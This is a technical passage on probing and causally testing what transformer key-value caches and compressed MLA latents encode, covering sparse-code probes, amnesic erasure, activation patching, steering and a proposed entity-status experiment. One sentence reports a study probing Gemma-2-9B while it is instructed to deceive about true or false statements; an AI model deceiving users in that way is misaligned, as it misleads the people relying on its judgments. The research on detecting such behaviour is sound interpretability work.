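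Variance is a poor guide to what a probe can decode, so none of this shows which properties of a token the keys or values hold. In the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Li and Subramani found that a single principal component accounts for at least 90% of the variance in the residual stream, because a few coordinates have extremely large values. Probes on those layers still predict inflection with 97% accuracy. Keys could likewise have a low effective rank and still encode parts of speech.

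The measurements suggest that one combined probe could hide a difference between keys and values. If a probe can decode sentence endings from a head's keys but not from its values, the head could use this property to select tokens but would not pass it on in linearly readable form. The reverse result would mean that the head can pass the property on but cannot select tokens by it.

In an MLA model, a researcher can run both probes on the content keys and values that each head rebuilds from the latent. Each head rebuilds them linearly, so a probe on them is a restricted version of a probe on the latent. In DeepSeek-V2, the latent is four times as wide as a head's content key, so each head can read at most a quarter of the latent's dimensions through its keys. Probing one head at a time would show which heads receive a property. Joining the keys of all heads could remove the restriction, because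 together they may contain everything in the latent.

Because keys are redundant across heads, good probe accuracy in ten heads with similar keys is closer to one finding than to ten. A probe on one head's values is more likely than a probe on its keys to miss information present in another head.

Li and Subramani come closest to probing values, with probes trained on attention-head outputs averaged over the heads of a layer. Lemma accuracy in the middle layers was about 20–40%, compared with 60–90% on the residual stream. Inflection accuracy stayed between 70% and 100%. The low lemma accuracy is weak evidence about a single token's cached value, because an attention output mixes the values of many tokens and averaging over heads discards more detail.

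### How to probe a sparse code

Because only a few features of a sparse code are active for any token, a researcher can ask whether one feature, or a handful, is enough to decode a label. For a yes/no label, the researcher first encodes the training tokens and scores each feature $j$ by how much its average activation differs between the classes:

$$s_j = \frac{\left|\,\bar z_j^{\,\text{yes}} - \bar z_j^{\,\text{no}}\right|}{\sigma_j},$$

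where $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation. The researcher keeps the $m$ highest-scoring features, fits logistic regression on them and repeats this for several values of $m$, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64, choosing among them on the validation set.

The selection must use only training data. Even if all 4,096 features were independent of each other and unrelated to the label, the largest difference would be nearly four standard errors from zero. A researcher who selected features on the test set would mistake that difference for a real effect. The autoencoder's training texts should also exclude the test documents.

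When labels are rare, a sparse probe can easily end up at the majority-class baseline, because its prediction depends only on its offset at tokens where none of the selected features is active. AUROC and recall are therefore more informative than accuracy here.

The main comparison is with an ordinary probe on the original key $k$, using the same tokens and a separately chosen penalty. A second probe, on the reconstruction $\hat{k}$, helps show where information is lost. If it does clearly worse than the probe on $k$, the autoencoder has dropped linearly readable information. If it does about as well but a probe on the few selected features does worse, the information is spread over more features. A probe on the full code can match any linear probe on $\hat{k}$ because the decoder is linear, and it may beat the probe on $k$ because the encoder is nonlinear.

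In practice, sparse codes have not reliably improved probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested them in settings where interpretable features might help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Probes on sparse codes did best on some datasets. But when the researchers used validation data to choose the best method, adding these probes to the ordinary options brought no consistent gain. They did not test codes of keys or values, for which the result could differ. Still, a sparse probe's success is not evidence that the code is useful until a probe on the original vector has been tested under the same conditions.

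### Sentence boundaries and separator tokens

There is little evidence on sentence boundaries. None of the studies above probes keys or values for them, and the features that Ma and colleagues describe don't provide that evidence either. One of their layer-16 features responds strongly to a comma, but also to "of", "and" and "the".

Compression experiments give an indirect clue. *SemantiCache* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shortens the cache by merging tokens with similar keys. Earlier work had observed that separators such as full stops and commas attract a lot of attention, so the method leaves their keys and values unchanged and merges other tokens only within the stretch between two separators. The paper compares this with two other ways of dividing the text for Llama-3-8B, keeping 20% of the cache each time, and reports average scores on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks.

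| Where merging is allowed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Between separators | 30.01 |
| Within blocks of 64 tokens | 28.22 |
| Anywhere in the text | 26.94 |
| No compression | 34.88 |

Dividing the text at separators worked best, but the comparison doesn't show whether the position of the cuts matters. Stretches between separators are usually much shorter than 64 tokens, so the method merges only close neighbours, which could help wherever the cuts fall. Random cuts that give stretches of the same lengths would be a fairer control. The separators also include commas, colons and line breaks, so many of the stretches are clauses or list items rather than sentences.

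Even a clear advantage for separators would not show that their keys or values mark the end of a sentence. The vector for a full stop could matter to the model because later tokens attend to full stops in general. A direct test would probe the keys and values of full stops separately, with the same controls as for the latent.

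## Testing whether the model uses what a probe decodes

A probe's accuracy shows that a label can be recovered from the latent, but the model may not use that information. The model applies its own matrices to the latent, and these may discard the coordinates the probe relies on.

### A label that no head can read

Consider a layer with one head and a latent of three coordinates. Tokens in names have the latent (3, 1, 2), and all other tokens have (1, 3, 2). The probe $c_1 - c_2$ gives +2 for names and −2 for everything else, so it is always right. Now suppose the up-projections are

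$$W_{UK} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{UV} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both latents produce the same content key, (4, 2), and the same value, (10, 6), so neither output distinguishes names from other tokens. The direction that separates the classes, $n = (1, -1, 0)$, lies in the null space of both matrices ($W_{UK}\,n = W_{UV}\,n = 0$). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding a vector from a matrix's null space to its input never changes its output. The label could still reach the head through the rotary key, which the model computes from the full vector.

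After training, a latent direction is unlikely to have exactly zero effect on every head in a layer. The small model of S and colleagues has eight heads with 48 content-key coordinates each. If the values are 64 wide, the heads together compute 896 weighted sums of the 128 latent coordinates, and the direction would have to contribute nothing to any of them. A single head computes only 112, however, so at least 16 dimensions of the latent have no effect on that head's content keys or values. Other directions may affect the heads too weakly to matter.

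### The key route and the value route

Suppose the latent of token $j$ shifts by $\delta u$, where $u$ is a direction of length one. Through the key, the shift changes the score that head $i$ computes for a later token $t$:

$$\Delta s = \frac{\delta\; q_{i,t}^{C} \cdot W_{UK}^{i}\, u}{\sqrt{d_h + d_R}}.$$

If token $j$ had the attention weight $a$ before, its new weight is

$$a' = \frac{a\, e^{\Delta s}}{1 - a + a\, e^{\Delta s}},$$

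so a score increase of 1 raises a weight of 10% to 23%. Through the value, with the attention weights held fixed, the shift changes what the head adds to the residual stream by

$$a\, \delta\; W_O^{i}\, W_{UV}^{i}\, u,$$

where $W_O^i$ is the matrix that writes the head's output back. For small shifts the two effects add up. The head's output before $W_O^i$ changes by about

$$a \left[\, \delta\, W_{UV}^{i}\, u + \Delta s\, (v_j - o_t) \,\right].$$

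The key route therefore matters only if the token's value $v_j$ differs from what the head was already collecting, $o_t$.

A researcher can compute the lengths of $W_{UK}^{i} u$ and $W_O^{i} W_{UV}^{i} u$ from the weights alone and compare them with the same lengths for random directions. If both are close to zero for every head, the direction $u$ has no appreciable effect through that layer's latent. Large values show only that the direction could matter, because its effect also depends on the queries, the attention weights and how later layers use the result.

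Weights can still be a useful guide. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied pairs of components in four language models. They compared how strongly the weights connect each pair with how strongly one component responded when they changed the other, and found a rank correlation of 0.73 across 81 pairs. These components communicate through the residual stream, so the figure might differ for a compressed latent.

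### Probe accuracy and performance

If models used whatever probes decode, models with better probe scores might also perform better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this for syntax in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover dependency trees and scored each by the share of correct links between words. They measured performance with BLiMP, a set of 67 grammar tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence, such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, which here ends in "donates".

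None of the three probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. The best explained about 5% of the variation between models after adjustment (p = 0.12), and the worst explained none. Two of the probes significantly predicted accuracy on agreement between pronouns like "herself" and their antecedents, but none did so for the other 12 groups of grammatical phenomena. A control probe for word meaning predicted scores on irregular word forms, so isolated matches like these may be coincidences.

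Agarwal and colleagues also examined single sentences. In three of four difficult tests, the probe's result on the decisive link, such as the one between subject and verb, matched the model's result on the pair only 40–60% of the time for most models. Unrelated errors would produce roughly the same rate. For example, if the probe and the model were each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, they would both be right or both be wrong in 52% of cases. Only 8 of the 67 tests had at least five models whose probe scores were significantly better on the pairs they passed than on the pairs they failed.

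The overall BLiMP scores of the 32 models differed by less than ten points, which makes any correlation hard to detect. A model could also use its syntactic information on every sentence and still fail some pairs for other reasons. The question of whether models use the probed representations therefore remains open, although Agarwal and colleagues argue that their result pre-empts it.

In *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) distinguish between retention (the information is still stored), accessibility (attention can still reach it) and use (the model draws on it for its answer). They tested five Llama and Qwen models on synthetic passages while deleting up to 90% of the cached keys and values. Linear probes on the residual stream predicted the category of the correct answer, such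 as person or location.

Probe scores and answers came apart in both directions. At moderate compression, some probe scores fell while the answers stayed good. At about 90%, invented answers became much more common, although probes could still decode some categories. The sharp rise coincided with a rise in the share of answer tokens that every head had lost:

$$\mathrm{GER} = \frac{\text{answer tokens deleted in all heads}}{\text{answer tokens}}.$$

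Some failures also occurred when this ratio was low. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues attribute them to heads that concentrate their attention on the same few tokens and cannot redirect it when those tokens are removed.

The probes are weak evidence that the models retained the answers without using them. A question beginning with "who" already suggests that the answer is a person, so a probe could decode that category even after the answer itself was lost. MLA also keeps a vector for every token, so it may not fail in the same ways as methods that delete tokens. But the distinction between retention, accessibility and use still applies to MLA. A probe on $c_{KV}$ tests retention, the up-projections and queries determine accessibility, and testing use requires changing something inside the model.

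### Erasing the property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a test based on removing a property from a model's vectors. They trained a linear classifier for the property, projected the vectors so that this classifier no longer worked, and repeated both steps until no new classifier did better than always guessing the majority class. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words from the altered vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

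| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority | Words right before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows show that how well a probe decodes a property can differ from how much the model uses it. The phrase probe has slightly more skill over its baseline than the entity probe (0.59 against 0.53), but removing phrase ends did not lower BERT's accuracy, while removing entity information lowered it by 11 points. These figures are for words that BERT could see in the input. For hidden words, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so phrase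 ends may matter a little there. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used this information.

The dependency result is much less clear, because random removal was nearly as destructive. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues checked whether the removal took out more than intended by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered to 96.1% for entities but only to 73.8% for dependency relations, so the dependency removal had also destroyed other information.

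*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with gentler methods. For dependency relations, the original method needed 779 projections, although BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. BERT then predicted 8.7% of words correctly, compared with 4.7% after random removal. Mean projection, which uses one direction per class, taken from the class averages, left accuracy at 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random removal. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about the labels, left it at 86.8%, compared with 93.7%. The model therefore used information tied to dependency relations, but much less than the first experiment suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the entity test because the data were unavailable.

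For a yes/no property of the latent, mean projection needs a single direction $u$, which runs from one class average to the other. With $m$ the midpoint between the averages,

$$c' = c - \left[u \cdot (c - m)\right] u.$$

After the removal, both classes have the same average on the training data, so a least-squares probe trained there can do no better than predicting a constant. The older method would remove too much here, because it took out 133 directions for named entities in BERT and the small model's latent has only 128 dimensions.

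Removing whole components is even less selective. For each property, Li and colleagues discarded the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that mattered most to it. Their loss measure rose most for entities, by 4.22, which multiplies perplexity by about 68 if the loss is in natural-log units. A model damaged that badly has lost far more than its information about entities. Li and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they warn of confounding information in the discarded heads.

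Erasure can also underestimate how much a model uses a property. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers disable one attention layer, another often compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same for single heads in several models, though the repair is partial and noisy. Ahmad and colleagues attribute much of this compensation to components that already oppose a signal in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes that opposition, so the output changes less than expected. In an MLA model, the other layers' latents and the rotary key can also carry the erased information. If erasing a property at one layer has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it.

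### Swapping in a latent from a matched sentence

Barez and colleagues contrast erasure with activation patching, which tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. To patch a cached latent, the researcher runs the model on a source sentence and saves one token's latent. The researcher then runs the model on a matched sentence, replaces the corresponding token's latent with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves towards the source sentence's output.

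If the two tokens differ, the swap also changes the word. "Pepper" as a dog's name and "Pepper" as a spice would avoid this, provided that both stand at the same position. Even then, the new latent brings along everything else the source context has left in it. A narrower swap replaces only the component along $u$:

$$c' = c + \left[u \cdot (c_{\text{source}} - c)\right] u.$$

The control shifts the latent by the same distance along random directions.

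Ahmad and colleagues tested such swaps on four models that had to judge statements true or false. They replaced the activity of one or two neurons with its value for a matched statement of the opposite kind. This removed 53–57% of the models' margin in favour of the correct verdict. They describe erasures and swaps as doses on one scale, where +1 is the unaltered value, 0 the midpoint and −1 the full swap. Setting a component to zero or to its average over a dataset can correspond to any point on this scale, which makes such ablations hard to compare.

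A swap along one direction can produce a vector that the model never computes on its own. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the natural vectors fill a circle of radius $r$, and combining one point's first coordinate with another point's second coordinate can give a point at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They found that several standard interventions push real models' vectors outside their natural range. This is harmless for some conclusions, but it can activate pathways that ordinary text never uses.

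The three-coordinate example shows how this can mislead. The third coordinate is 2 for every token, so it carries no information, but both matrices read it. Let $u$ be an equal mixture of the separating direction $n$ and the third coordinate, and suppose a researcher replaces the component along $u$ of an ordinary word's latent with that of a name's latent. The word's latent becomes (2, 2, 3.41), and its key changes from (4, 2) to (4, 3.41). The output may change, and the researcher may conclude that the head uses name status, even though names and other words have identical keys in normal operation. Grant and colleagues cite earlier work that demonstrated this kind of interaction.

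A length check would flag the altered vector in this case. The normalisation gives all latents the same length once their fixed coordinate weights are divided out. Both original vectors in the example have length 3.74, while the altered one has length 4.43.

### Moving the latent along the probe's direction

Steering adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $u$ to the latent, $c' = c + \alpha u$, and measures the output at several values of $\alpha$. Random directions with the same $\alpha$ serve as the control. The probe's own weight vector is often a poor choice for $u$, even though it is the obvious one.

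In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used a probe to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's vector at the last token of their name. They then swapped the component along the probe's direction between people and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the source person's. Without a swap, the mean squared error was 13.7.

| Direction | Error of the probe | Error after the swap |
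|---|---|---|
| Probe without a weight penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the swaps themselves | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The probe that decoded best had no effect on the model. Emneby and colleagues explain this with the weight that a least-squares probe gives to each principal component of the vectors:

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the label}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}.$$

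Without a penalty ($\lambda = 0$), a component that hardly varies can receive a very large weight because of a tiny accidental covariance. The low probe error is partly an artefact of evaluating the probe on its 8,000 training examples. With 4,096 weights, even random labels would give an error of about 0.49 instead of 1. But the unpenalised probe also failed in a small model where the researchers could enumerate every possible input. Its error after the intervention was 0.214, compared with 0.002 for ridge. They recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of the intervention rather than by probe accuracy.

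Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided probe weights for a related reason. The weights also cancel noise, so they may not point from one class to the other. In their experiment with copied reasoning vectors, they rotated the last vector of each question's prompt towards a direction built mainly from the average of the vectors that had led to the right answer. This raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%. Rotating instead towards the average of the unsuccessful vectors, a well-matched control, lowered it to 9%.

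Linear probes could predict which vectors would succeed on new questions, but adding what the successful vectors had in common, as one direction per task averaged over all questions, left accuracy at 46%. The directions for single questions probably worked because they came from vectors already known to yield that question's answer.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a probe reads with those that affect the output. They used a sparse autoencoder to split Gemma-2-9B's vectors into features while the model, instructed to deceive, judged statements true or false. Of the 100 features most aligned with a truth probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's verdict was most sensitive. On held-out statements, removing 28 features from both lists changed 12.2% of verdicts. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only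 for the probe changed 8.5%, and removing random features changed 1.0%. The features that ranked high only for the probe therefore also mattered, and the gap between 12.2% and 8.5% is modest. All outputs remained valid answers, so the edits had not simply broken the model.

Large steps can produce unnatural vectors, as swaps can. Rotating the latent preserves its length, but the result may still be unlike any natural latent. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead steers vectors along the curved surface on which the natural ones lie. This could matter for a graded property such as position, whose values may not lie on a straight line.

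### Why disruption attribution is correlational

S and colleagues did not run any of these tests. To find out which layers' latents matter, they added random noise to the embeddings of three early tokens in 100 examples, with five trials each. For every layer $\ell$ and position $j$, they measured how much the latent changed and multiplied this by the drop in the probability of the correct next token:

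$$D_{\ell,j} = \left(1 - \cos(c_{\ell,j}^{\text{clean}},\, c_{\ell,j}^{\text{noisy}})\right) \cdot \max(0,\; p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}).$$

The second factor is the same for every layer in a trial, so the ranking of layers within a trial depends only on how much each latent changed, not on whether the change affected the output. A layer could rank first even if its latent changed only along directions that no attention head reads.

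S and colleagues say that the score is correlational. Layer 15 has the highest score, 1.00 after scaling, and layer 12, which contains all the induction heads, has 0.50. Layer 15's down-projection also has the highest effective rank, and they think this agreement suggests a causal role. But the agreement may be mechanical, since a matrix that passes on more directions could also pass on more of the noise.

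A causal version would put the clean latent of one layer and position back into the noisy run and measure the recovery:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

S and colleagues leave this experiment to future work. It would show which latents matter, though not which of their properties do.

### Putting sparse keys back into the model

Ma and colleagues intervened on the cache by replacing the keys in one layer of each model with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. They then measured perplexity (lower is better) and average accuracy on five question sets.

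| Model and layer | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, 8 features | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, layer 16 | 5.245 | 5.149 | 45.1% | 45.5% |
| Yi-9B, layer 28 | 5.132 | 5.106 | 45.2% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B, layer 16 | 5.260 | 5.242 | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 22 | 5.301 | 5.272 | 39.5% | 38.7% |

Performance barely changed with eight features, although they omit about a third of a typical key's squared length. Because perplexity improved slightly, Ma and colleagues propose that the discarded part is noise that interferes with attention. A simpler explanation is that they trained the autoencoders on WikiText-2 and measured perplexity on its test set, so the reconstructions may favour that kind of text. Another is that the dense baseline may not be the original model. The paper calls it a "full-rank reconstruction", so its keys may also have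 passed through the autoencoder, with 128 active features instead of the 32 used in training.

Because only one layer was altered, the other layers could also have compensated for the change. Replacing every key in that layer with the average key would show how much the layer's keys matter.

Even with these controls, the experiment would test whether the reconstruction as a whole is good enough for the model. Because it tests all properties of the key together, success would not show whether the model uses names, grammar or any other particular property. To test a labelled property, a researcher would have to remove only the features tied to that label and compare the damage with that from removing equally active random features, much as Tiwari and colleagues did.

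### A complete test for entity status

Nobody has yet shown whether an MLA model uses entity information in $c_{KV}$. S and colleagues suggest removing the entity-related directions and observing the induction heads. A fuller test would use pairs such as these, which the model continues with its next token:

- "Who barked at you? Pepper did. Mom smiled at"
- "What made you sneeze? Pepper did. Mom smiled at"

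The first should favour "him" or "her", the second "it". A continuous measure of this preference is

$$M = \ln\left[p(\text{him}) + p(\text{her})\right] - \ln p(\text{it}).$$

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends a more sensitive measure than right-or-wrong scores, which miss changes when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. It also calls for matched controls on new data and a check that the code changes only the intended component. For a compressed key-value latent, the edit must come after normalisation and before the up-projections.

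The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Collect about 40 words that can be names or ordinary words, such as "Pepper", "Daisy" and "Ginger", with five pairs for each. Vary the opening questions so that no single word gives away the label, and keep the target token at the same position within each pair. Drop pairs for which the unaltered model has no clear preference.
2. Use half of the words to find the direction $u$, as the average difference between the name's latent and the ordinary word's latent. Also try the weights of a penalised probe, and choose between the two, and among the layers, on these words only.
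3. On the other half, alter the latent of the ordinary word in the ways listed below, and rescale it to its natural length each time. Report the share of the gap that each edit closes, $(M_{\text{edited}} - M_{\text{ordinary}})/(M_{\text{name}} - M_{\text{ordinary}})$, with an interval from resampling words.
4. Repeat the swap with the altered latent supplied only to the key up-projection, then only to the value up-projection, to separate the two routes.
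5. Repeat it in all layers at once, and check that the same edits do little harm to predictions on ordinary stories.

| Edit | Expected share of the gap if the model uses $u$ |
|---|---|
| Whole latent from the name sentence | The largest |
| Component along $u$ from the name sentence | Much of the whole-latent effect |
| Component along $u$ set to the midpoint | About half the effect of the full swap, if the response is linear |
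| Component along $u$ from another ordinary-word sentence | Near zero |
| Equal shift along 200 random directions | Near zero |

The random directions should be ones along which natural latents vary about as much as they do along $u$.

Even swapping the whole latent will probably give a share well below 100%, because later tokens can also attend to "barked" or "sneeze". If swapping the whole latent has an effect but swapping along $u$ does not, the model uses something in the latent other than this direction. If a swap works only when it covers all layers, the information is redundant across them. If swapping the whole latent in every layer changes nothing, the model must be using the other words or the rotary key.
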